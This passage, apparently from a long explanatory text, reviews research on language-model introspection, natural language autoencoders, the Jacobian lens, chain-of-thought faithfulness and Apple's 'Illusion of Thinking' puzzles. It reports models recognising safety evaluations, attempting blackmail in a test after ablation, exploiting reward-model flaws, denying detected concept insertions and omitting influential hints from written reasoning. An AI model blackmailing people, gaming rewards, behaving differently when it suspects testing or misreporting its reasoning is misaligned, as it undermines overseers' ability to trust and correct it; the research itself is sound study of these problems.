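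In March 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. According to *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9 per cent of insertions and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7 per cent, again without false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald also found that detecting an insertion and naming the concept are separate. Inserting the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread in answer to any question, so a model that detected only that something was odd would still often name the right concept. In the same month, researchers at Anthropic reported that the ability to detect insertions develops during the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that naming the concept seems to rely on a different process.

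A model may also detect an insertion and deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always answered that nothing had happened, but its residual stream contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect, the share of insertions the model reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been inserted. Its score rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would score 3.17. A model's denial that it has access to its own states is thus no more reliable than its account of carrying the 1, and may only reflect what the model has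 learned to write about itself.

These results could be explained without introspection. For instance, an inserted pattern might disturb the model so that it says yes to all sorts of questions. Trials with nothing inserted can't rule this out, because nothing disturbs the model in them. A better check is to insert the pattern and ask questions whose right answer is no.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this work in December, repeated the experiments on many models and tested several such alternatives. Shiller found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. Only the developers can fully examine the most promising candidates for introspection, so Shiller thinks it is up to those companies to show that their models are different. That seems fair, since ordinary training doesn't obviously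 require a model to describe its own activations correctly.

Even perfect detection of inserted patterns would not have helped the model explain how it added 36 and 59. Inserted patterns are abnormal, and a model could detect abnormal activations without having any access to its normal ones. Saying that a concept is present is also much easier than saying which procedure led to an answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe one small set of its internal patterns, each linked to a word, much better than the rest. A model might therefore be able to report that it has "rabbit" in mind for the end of a line and still have no access to how it adds.

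## Two methods that turn activations into words

A model's own account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, and an attribution graph takes a trained researcher an hour or more to read. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that get words directly from activations. Natural language autoencoders train a copy of the model to describe an activation. The Jacobian lens calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Both outputs are far shorter and clearer than a numerical trace, but their usefulness depends on whether the words accurately reflect the computation.

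### A description that has to rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers. Training rewards the pair for making that list close to the original activation. The method tests descriptions this way because nobody has a correct description to compare them with.

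The activation is the residual stream at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up. The verbaliser's prompt contains a special token, and the researchers replace its embedding with the activation, so the model reads the activation as if it were a word. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers compare the average error with that of a reconstructor that always guesses the mean activation:

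variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error when guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it reads an activation as a word. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both copies on these summaries. That brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by making the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even though the score rose.

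The descriptions can help researchers trace a model's behavior to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian came up in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, and they suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

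The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, the description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the other rhymes to match, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time.

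In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, odd answers became much more common. This result is more informative than the mouse example because the edit didn't contain the kind of word the model then produced. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

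### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one transcript and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

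To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of whether the model destroys files, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

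The comparison with ordinary conversations is essential because each transcript has 50 descriptions, and a single mention of a test makes it count as aware. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test wrongly, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case. It rose when they shifted the model's activations towards those it has when told it is being tested, and fell when they shifted them the other way.

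These checks show that the measure responds to something relevant, but the 26 per cent figure does not measure how strongly the model believes anything. One description counted as showing awareness was that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model might recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without representing that someone is testing it now. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged.

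Anthropic also gave the method to an AI agent to find out why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model put chocolate in recipes, for example, because training had taught it about supposed flaws in reward models (the programs that score responses during training) and how to exploit them. Without access to the training data, the agent found this cause in 12 to 15 per cent of trials with natural language autoencoders, and in under 3 per cent with other interpretability tools.

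That is a clear improvement, though the agent still failed in most trials. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the oddly trained model, so it had already learned about the flaws, and its descriptions might have come from that training rather than from the activation. However, verbalisers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but never reward models, which would be surprising if their descriptions came only from that earlier training. The source of the clue matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what an activation contains, though it may not matter much to an auditor.

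### Whether good reconstruction shows that a description is true

A description of the rabbit couplet included a quote, "Wearing my white jacket", that was nowhere in the text. Readers can catch inventions like this by checking the prompt, but they can't use the prompt to check a claim that the model is planning something or suspects a test.

The training objective doesn't rule out invented details, because a false description can help to rebuild an activation. One verbaliser, given a text about Korean historical records, named a real Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. In a hypothetical example where the mean activation is zero, the activation is 10 in a direction for Korean history and 1 in a direction for the source. A description that gets the subject right and the source wrong might lead to a reconstruction of 10 and −1. The squared error would be 4, compared with 101 for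 guessing the mean, so the description would explain 96 per cent of the variance despite naming the wrong source.

The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the verbaliser's words stand for something other than their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor doesn't depend on odd wording, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true. Paraphrasing or translating a false claim doesn't make it true, and the reconstructor could have learned which activations usually accompany that claim.

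Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The reconstructions improved during training, while the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Claims were more reliable when they described a text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

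The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could draw conclusions that the studied model had not drawn. For example, an activation might contain only the facts that an engineer is having an affair and that the assistant has access to his email, and the verbaliser could infer from these that the scenario looks staged. Like Sutter and colleagues' flexible translations, the verbaliser might add some of the information it seems to find in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing them by other means.

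In one such case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum that comes to 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

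### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens doesn't use a second model to write a description, so it can't produce a made-up one in the same way. It developed from an earlier method called the logit lens. The logit lens takes the table that produces the logits after the last layer, applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring words.

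This works well near the final layer. In earlier layers, it often gives meaningless fragments, because the same direction in the residual stream can stand for different things at different layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues correct for this by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the residual stream at the final layer.

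If raising one number in the middle of the model by 0.01 raises another number at the end by 0.02, the effect is 2. A table of these effects for every pair of numbers is called a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over a thousand passages, and over all pairs of a token and the same or a later token:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer at token t′, and E stands for the average. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

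lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the table that produces the logits, and norm is a rescaling the model also uses. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves its input unchanged.

Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, the final table uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "planet", and the later layers swap the two numbers. J_ℓ then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). For a middle-layer activation of (0, 3), the logit lens gives "planet". The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (3, 0), so it correctly gives "spider".

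The averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one prompt. An activation for spiders makes "8" more likely in a question about legs and might make "web" more likely in a story. Over many passages, these particular effects mostly average out, and the tendency to mention spiders remains.

One test question required working out that a planet was Mars and then recalling its colour. The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive layers, while the logit lens found "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, gave "red" from early on. It predicted the next token better than the other two methods but was the worst at finding the intermediate steps.

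The Jacobian lens gives one direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector, for every token in the vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than there are numbers in the residual stream, so a sum of enough of them could match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as whatever a sum of only a few vectors, usually up to 25, can express. In the activations they measured, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

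### Report, control and silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens gave "Soccer". When they replaced the J-lens vector for soccer with an equally strong one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They expected a result like this because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on the model's words.

The model also uses these vectors for intermediate steps, which was less predictable. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" along the way. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

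Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, typically by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as it should if the model uses the animal to find the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same layers. The lens can also show longer sequences. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it gave 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

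The researchers also checked whether the part of the activation outside the J-space could have the same effect. They found a concept's full activation pattern without using the lens, split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers when asked to name one | Answer to a two-step question follows the swap |
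|---|---|---|
| The word's J-lens vector | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the full pattern | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the pattern | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the patterns' variance in the naming test, and about 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step questions. The last row suggests that the rest of the pattern affects the answer mainly by changing what later layers put into the J-space. This is the paper's strongest evidence that these directions have a special role.

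The evidence that a model can control them is weaker. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, and the model still copied the sentence correctly. But mentioning a concept in the prompt had nearly as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about something had little effect compared with mentioning it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant did reduce its presence, so the model has some control, but less than the citrus example suggests.

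The model can use the same J-lens vector to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. At ordinary strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them within it in directions that the lens misses.

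Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when it contains the relevant information. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model can also break lines of text at the right width without a character count appearing in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, the count did appear, and changing it changed the answer from 46 to 65.

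### Removing the J-space

To see what the model could do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to produce, so that it could still say the answer.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all two-step questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging whether a text was positive or a sentence grammatical. Most next-token predictions in ordinary text changed far less than the answers to two-step questions.

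Researchers found the same contrast with a more limited intervention, in which they switched off the roughly 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that are especially good at carrying J-space contents from one token to another. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for randomly chosen heads. But in the experiment where researchers insert a concept and ask the model what it notices, it reduced correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent.

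Anthropic overstates the losses when it says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The model could still pick the odd one out of a list, and it solved school mathematics problems much better when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. Most of the tasks it still did well also let it choose from given options or copy from a passage, while most of those it did worse required it to produce something the prompt didn't contain. That difference may account for part of the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a task will need the J-space.

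They also removed only the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" while Sonnet 4.5 took the blackmail test. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of transcripts, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, up from none. The natural language autoencoders had suggested that models often suspect a test without writing so. This experiment shows that such a representation also affects what a model does. Suspicion was not the main reason for the good behaviour, however, since the model still did not attempt blackmail in 93 per cent of trials.

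### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In his theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain at the same time. Information becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes.

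The researchers found some of the structure that the theory predicts. The J-space has interpretable contents only in the layers from about a third of the way up the model to shortly before the output. In those layers, the feed-forward step amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, with one or two at any single layer.

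A model has no direct equivalent of the loops that keep information active in the brain, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a stack of layers can serve the same function as a loop for a limited number of steps, and that a model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back. They did not show that the processes outside the J-space form separate specialised modules, which the theory supposes they do.

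The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a version that works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. Some of the lens's readings make no sense, and the researchers don't know why. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

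The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the brain version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery a landmark because it makes their theory testable in a system that researchers can fully inspect. They had discussed drafts with Anthropic, which ran new experiments in response.

One experiment concerned ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the workspace in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a mixture of two countries' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about the layer where the J-space begins, it was close to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the rest of the activation made the same switch only slightly later, so the switch hardly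 distinguishes the J-space.

Another experiment used sentences that imply a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the researchers asked it to name any other country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before. Psychologists take the ability to hold back an obvious answer as a sign of deliberate control in people. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing whether the J-space helps to link words across a gap. In preliminary results, removing it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a sequence from the first when other words separated them, but not when they were adjacent.

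Anthropic published three commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it is used. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules as global workspace theory describes.

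Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the weakest claim strong but want more evidence for the others. The lens selects directions that have large effects on the output, so it's not surprising that many parts of the model respond to them. One representation might be available because it helps with arithmetic and another because it helps with stories, with little connection between them. This objection seems right, because the experiments with countries show several tasks using one representation, not many representations sharing one mechanism.

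The basic findings have some independent support. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the modular addition network, replicated some of them on a model with public parameters. Before the Jacobian lens existed, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate step in two-step questions and to redirect the answer. Chalnev developed a method very similar to natural language autoencoders at about the same time as Anthropic. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that talk of subjective experience will seem unnecessary once science explains access to information. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether language models have such experience.

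### What the word "thoughts" adds

Anthropic uses the word "thoughts" in two ways. Its summary of natural language autoencoders describes activations in general as encoding Claude's thoughts. Its summary of the J-space uses the word mainly for what the lens detects there, as opposed to automatic processing. In this narrower sense, most of what an activation contains isn't part of any thought, so a description used to rebuild the whole activation mixes thoughts with a lot of other content.

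The experiments support the narrower use if a thought is a state with content that a system can report and reason with. The "spider" vector is as good a candidate for content as the "Texas" features, and the swap from soccer to rugby shows that the model can also report what such vectors represent. Neither the "spider" vector nor the "Texas" features are evidence that the model infers in Boghossian's strict sense.

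But a thought in the everyday sense is usually a claim that can be true or false, such as "spiders have eight legs". The lens produces only lists of words, such as "spider, legs, eight", which are neither true nor false. If it gives "fake" while the model reads an email, a reader can't tell from the list whether the email is fake, describes a fake, or comes from someone who suspects one. Gurnee and colleagues recognise that the model may connect its concepts in ways the lens can't show. Natural language autoencoders do produce whole sentences, but their verbalisers were first trained on another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, so the form of the sentences may come partly from that training.

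One might expect calling these states thoughts to help researchers predict something new, and Gurnee and colleagues did make a successful prediction. They predicted that if a model reasons silently with representations of words it could say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections when interrupted mid-task, without training its behaviour on the task itself. On a test of whether it would admit that an AI agent had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honest" raised the score to 0.22.

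This is impressive support for the claim that the J-space affects behaviour. But the researchers could have made the prediction without the word "thought", because it came from a specific claim about how the model uses its representations. The word is convenient shorthand for that claim, but it can suggest more than the evidence supports. For example, when Claude fails to keep a forbidden topic out of its J-space, "damn" often appears there too, and Anthropic writes that it is as though Claude were recognising its own lapse. Gurnee and colleagues more cautiously report that "damn" appeared after instructions to avoid a topic and not after instructions to think about it. They have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, causes it.

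## Written reasoning, silent reasoning and the "illusion of thinking"

Users can't see the "thoughts" that Anthropic finds in activations. Most people know "thinking" as the label that chatbots put on a reasoning model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems that "think" in human language, with the quotation marks in the original. Whether the marks are needed depends on what the text does for the model and how much of the work of reaching an answer happens without it.

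### Why writing out steps helps

A sequence can start from any whole number and follow one rule, which halves a number if it is even and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, this gives 82, 41, 124, 62, 31 and so on. Nobody knows a general shortcut to the hundredth number, so one has to work out the earlier ones first. A model that answers immediately has to do all of this in one forward pass. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, that pass has 32 layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, so the model will fail if the sequence is long enough. If the model writes the numbers down, it only has to work out the next number each time.

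Keeping the results in its activations would help the model less. Attention lets a model look back at earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what lower layers computed there. The lower layers at the next token therefore can't use a result that first appeared in the top layer, unless the model puts it into the token it writes. Apertus has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, so one token can carry at most 17 bits, while the residual stream at one position takes up 65,536 bits if each of its 4,096 numbers takes 16.

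In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal mathematically compare transformers that answer immediately with those that write out steps first. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits, a transformer that answers immediately can't solve some simple problems for inputs of every length. One example is following a machine with a handful of states through a long list of instructions. A transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These results are about whether suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

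### How training shapes the text

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual way to train a reasoning model. The model first imitates long worked solutions, then goes through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with such training to mid-2023.

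Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, set out the arithmetic of one common method. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A false start in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

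Rewarding only the final answer still favours useful steps over many problems, because they occur more often in successful attempts. But this training does not directly reward steps for being true, relevant or complete.

Some habits remain after this training without helping much. Ding and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" in the responses of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found an average of 106 per response. When they made these words much less likely, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems barely changed, and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Inserting a single "wait" into responses that had none made further ones about a hundred times more likely over the next 20 tokens. Repeated "waits" are therefore partly an effect of the earlier ones, though a reader may take them for second thoughts.

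### The puzzles in Apple's study

The best-known attack on the idea that reasoning models think came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, so they chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
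- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a line change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, 25 times at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 per cent of attempts with eight disks and in none with nine. The models mostly failed at two puzzles with shorter solutions, Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves).

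Shojaee and colleagues also compared two of the models with versions that don't write a chain of thought. The plain versions did as well or better on easy puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on moderately hard puzzles, and both failed on the hardest. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote more at first, but they began to write less near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, though they were mostly far below their length limits. Including a solution procedure in the prompt made almost no difference.

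"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that reasoning models don't develop general reasoning abilities that hold up once problems pass a certain complexity, and that the approach behind these models may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Slips, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the experiments had measured how much text the models could output rather than how well they could reason. Lawsen was plainly right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that the researchers had counted every failure on these cases against the models. The researchers later dropped these cases and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

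The number of pairs is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of people the boat holds. In the paper's tests on solvable cases, models solved instances with more than a hundred pairs. With a large boat, even many pairs are easy to move, so failing with three pairs and succeeding with a hundred is less surprising than it sounds.

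Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for the Tower of Hanoi grows quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution if each move is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

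Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is enough for the full solution with eight disks but not with 15. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, as one did when it wrote that it would not continue the pattern "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50, whereas stopping early would have left a short list of correct moves.

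The last column of the table suggests a better explanation. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong would seem to collapse between five and ten disks, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also uses compounding errors to explain why some puzzles are harder than others for such models. Shojaee and colleagues answer that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. That rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but the most probable token can still be wrong.

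A constant error rate per move can't explain all of Claude's results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. If it made one error per hundred moves, it would also have solved the 11-move River Crossing puzzle about 90% of the time. River Crossing is therefore better evidence of a weakness in reasoning than Tower of Hanoi, because the model has to check several constraints at every crossing.

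The finding about supplied procedures is also less striking than it looks. The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi contained a complete method, but the one for Checker Jumping contained only a general search procedure that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to do the searching.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that writing a program tests something else. They compare it to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, and cite the Chinese room to argue that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem.

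Their comparison is a little unfair, because the student didn't write the software. Unlike a list of 255 moves, a correct program works for every number of disks and shows that the model can state the general method. But this program is a standard exercise for beginners, so the model may have recalled it. Together, the experiments show that the models of 2025 could state a method they couldn't reliably carry out at length. The same is true of many people, although Shojaee and colleagues didn't test human participants.

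### What AI's mathematical results settle

In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus describes how jarring it was to read about this collapse and then see reasoning models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt.

This result is strong evidence against the broad conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have copied the solution from its training text. A proof also needs many steps that fit together, and one invalid step can ruin it. Whatever stopped DeepSeek-R1 at nine disks was not a general barrier to long, original reasoning in models of this kind.

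A model's success at writing proofs doesn't refute the narrower finding that certain models made mistakes in long mechanical tasks. A mathematician can prove a deep theorem and still get a long multiplication wrong. A model working on a proof can also go back over its draft and repair a bad step or take another route, whereas in the Apple experiments one wrong move anywhere in the final list meant failure.

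We also can't tell from the proof how the model found it, or whether the chain of thought describes that process. Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another, and a valid proof has this form. But a proof is valid however it was found. A program that printed every possible string of tokens would eventually print every proof, though there are far too many strings for this to work in practice. The model must therefore have had some way of choosing promising steps, which is the kind of inner processing that Block thought intelligence required.

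### Whether the written steps are faithful

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its account of carrying the 1 after its answer, so the account could not have influenced that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it may still be unfaithful, either because it leaves out something that affected the answer or because it had no effect on the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning omits things that influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of its chains of thought and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. The rest contained an argument for the answer but didn't mention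 the hint.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. Replacing the steps with rows of dots removed the benefit of writing them out, so the extra forward passes alone did not explain that benefit.

Models can learn to use filler dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman used specially designed training to teach small transformers to solve problems with rows of dots in place of written reasoning steps. The transformers solved some problems this way that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. The dots help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute in parallel. But every dot is the same, so a dot can't carry a result from the top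 layer back to the bottom, and dots would not help with a sequence in which each number depends on the one before it.

The most sceptical view comes from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), they argue that calling a model's intermediate text "thoughts" is a harmful metaphor because it gives users unwarranted confidence in the answers and leads researchers to ask the wrong questions. They suggest the text may help because it makes a right answer more likely, whether or not its steps mean anything.

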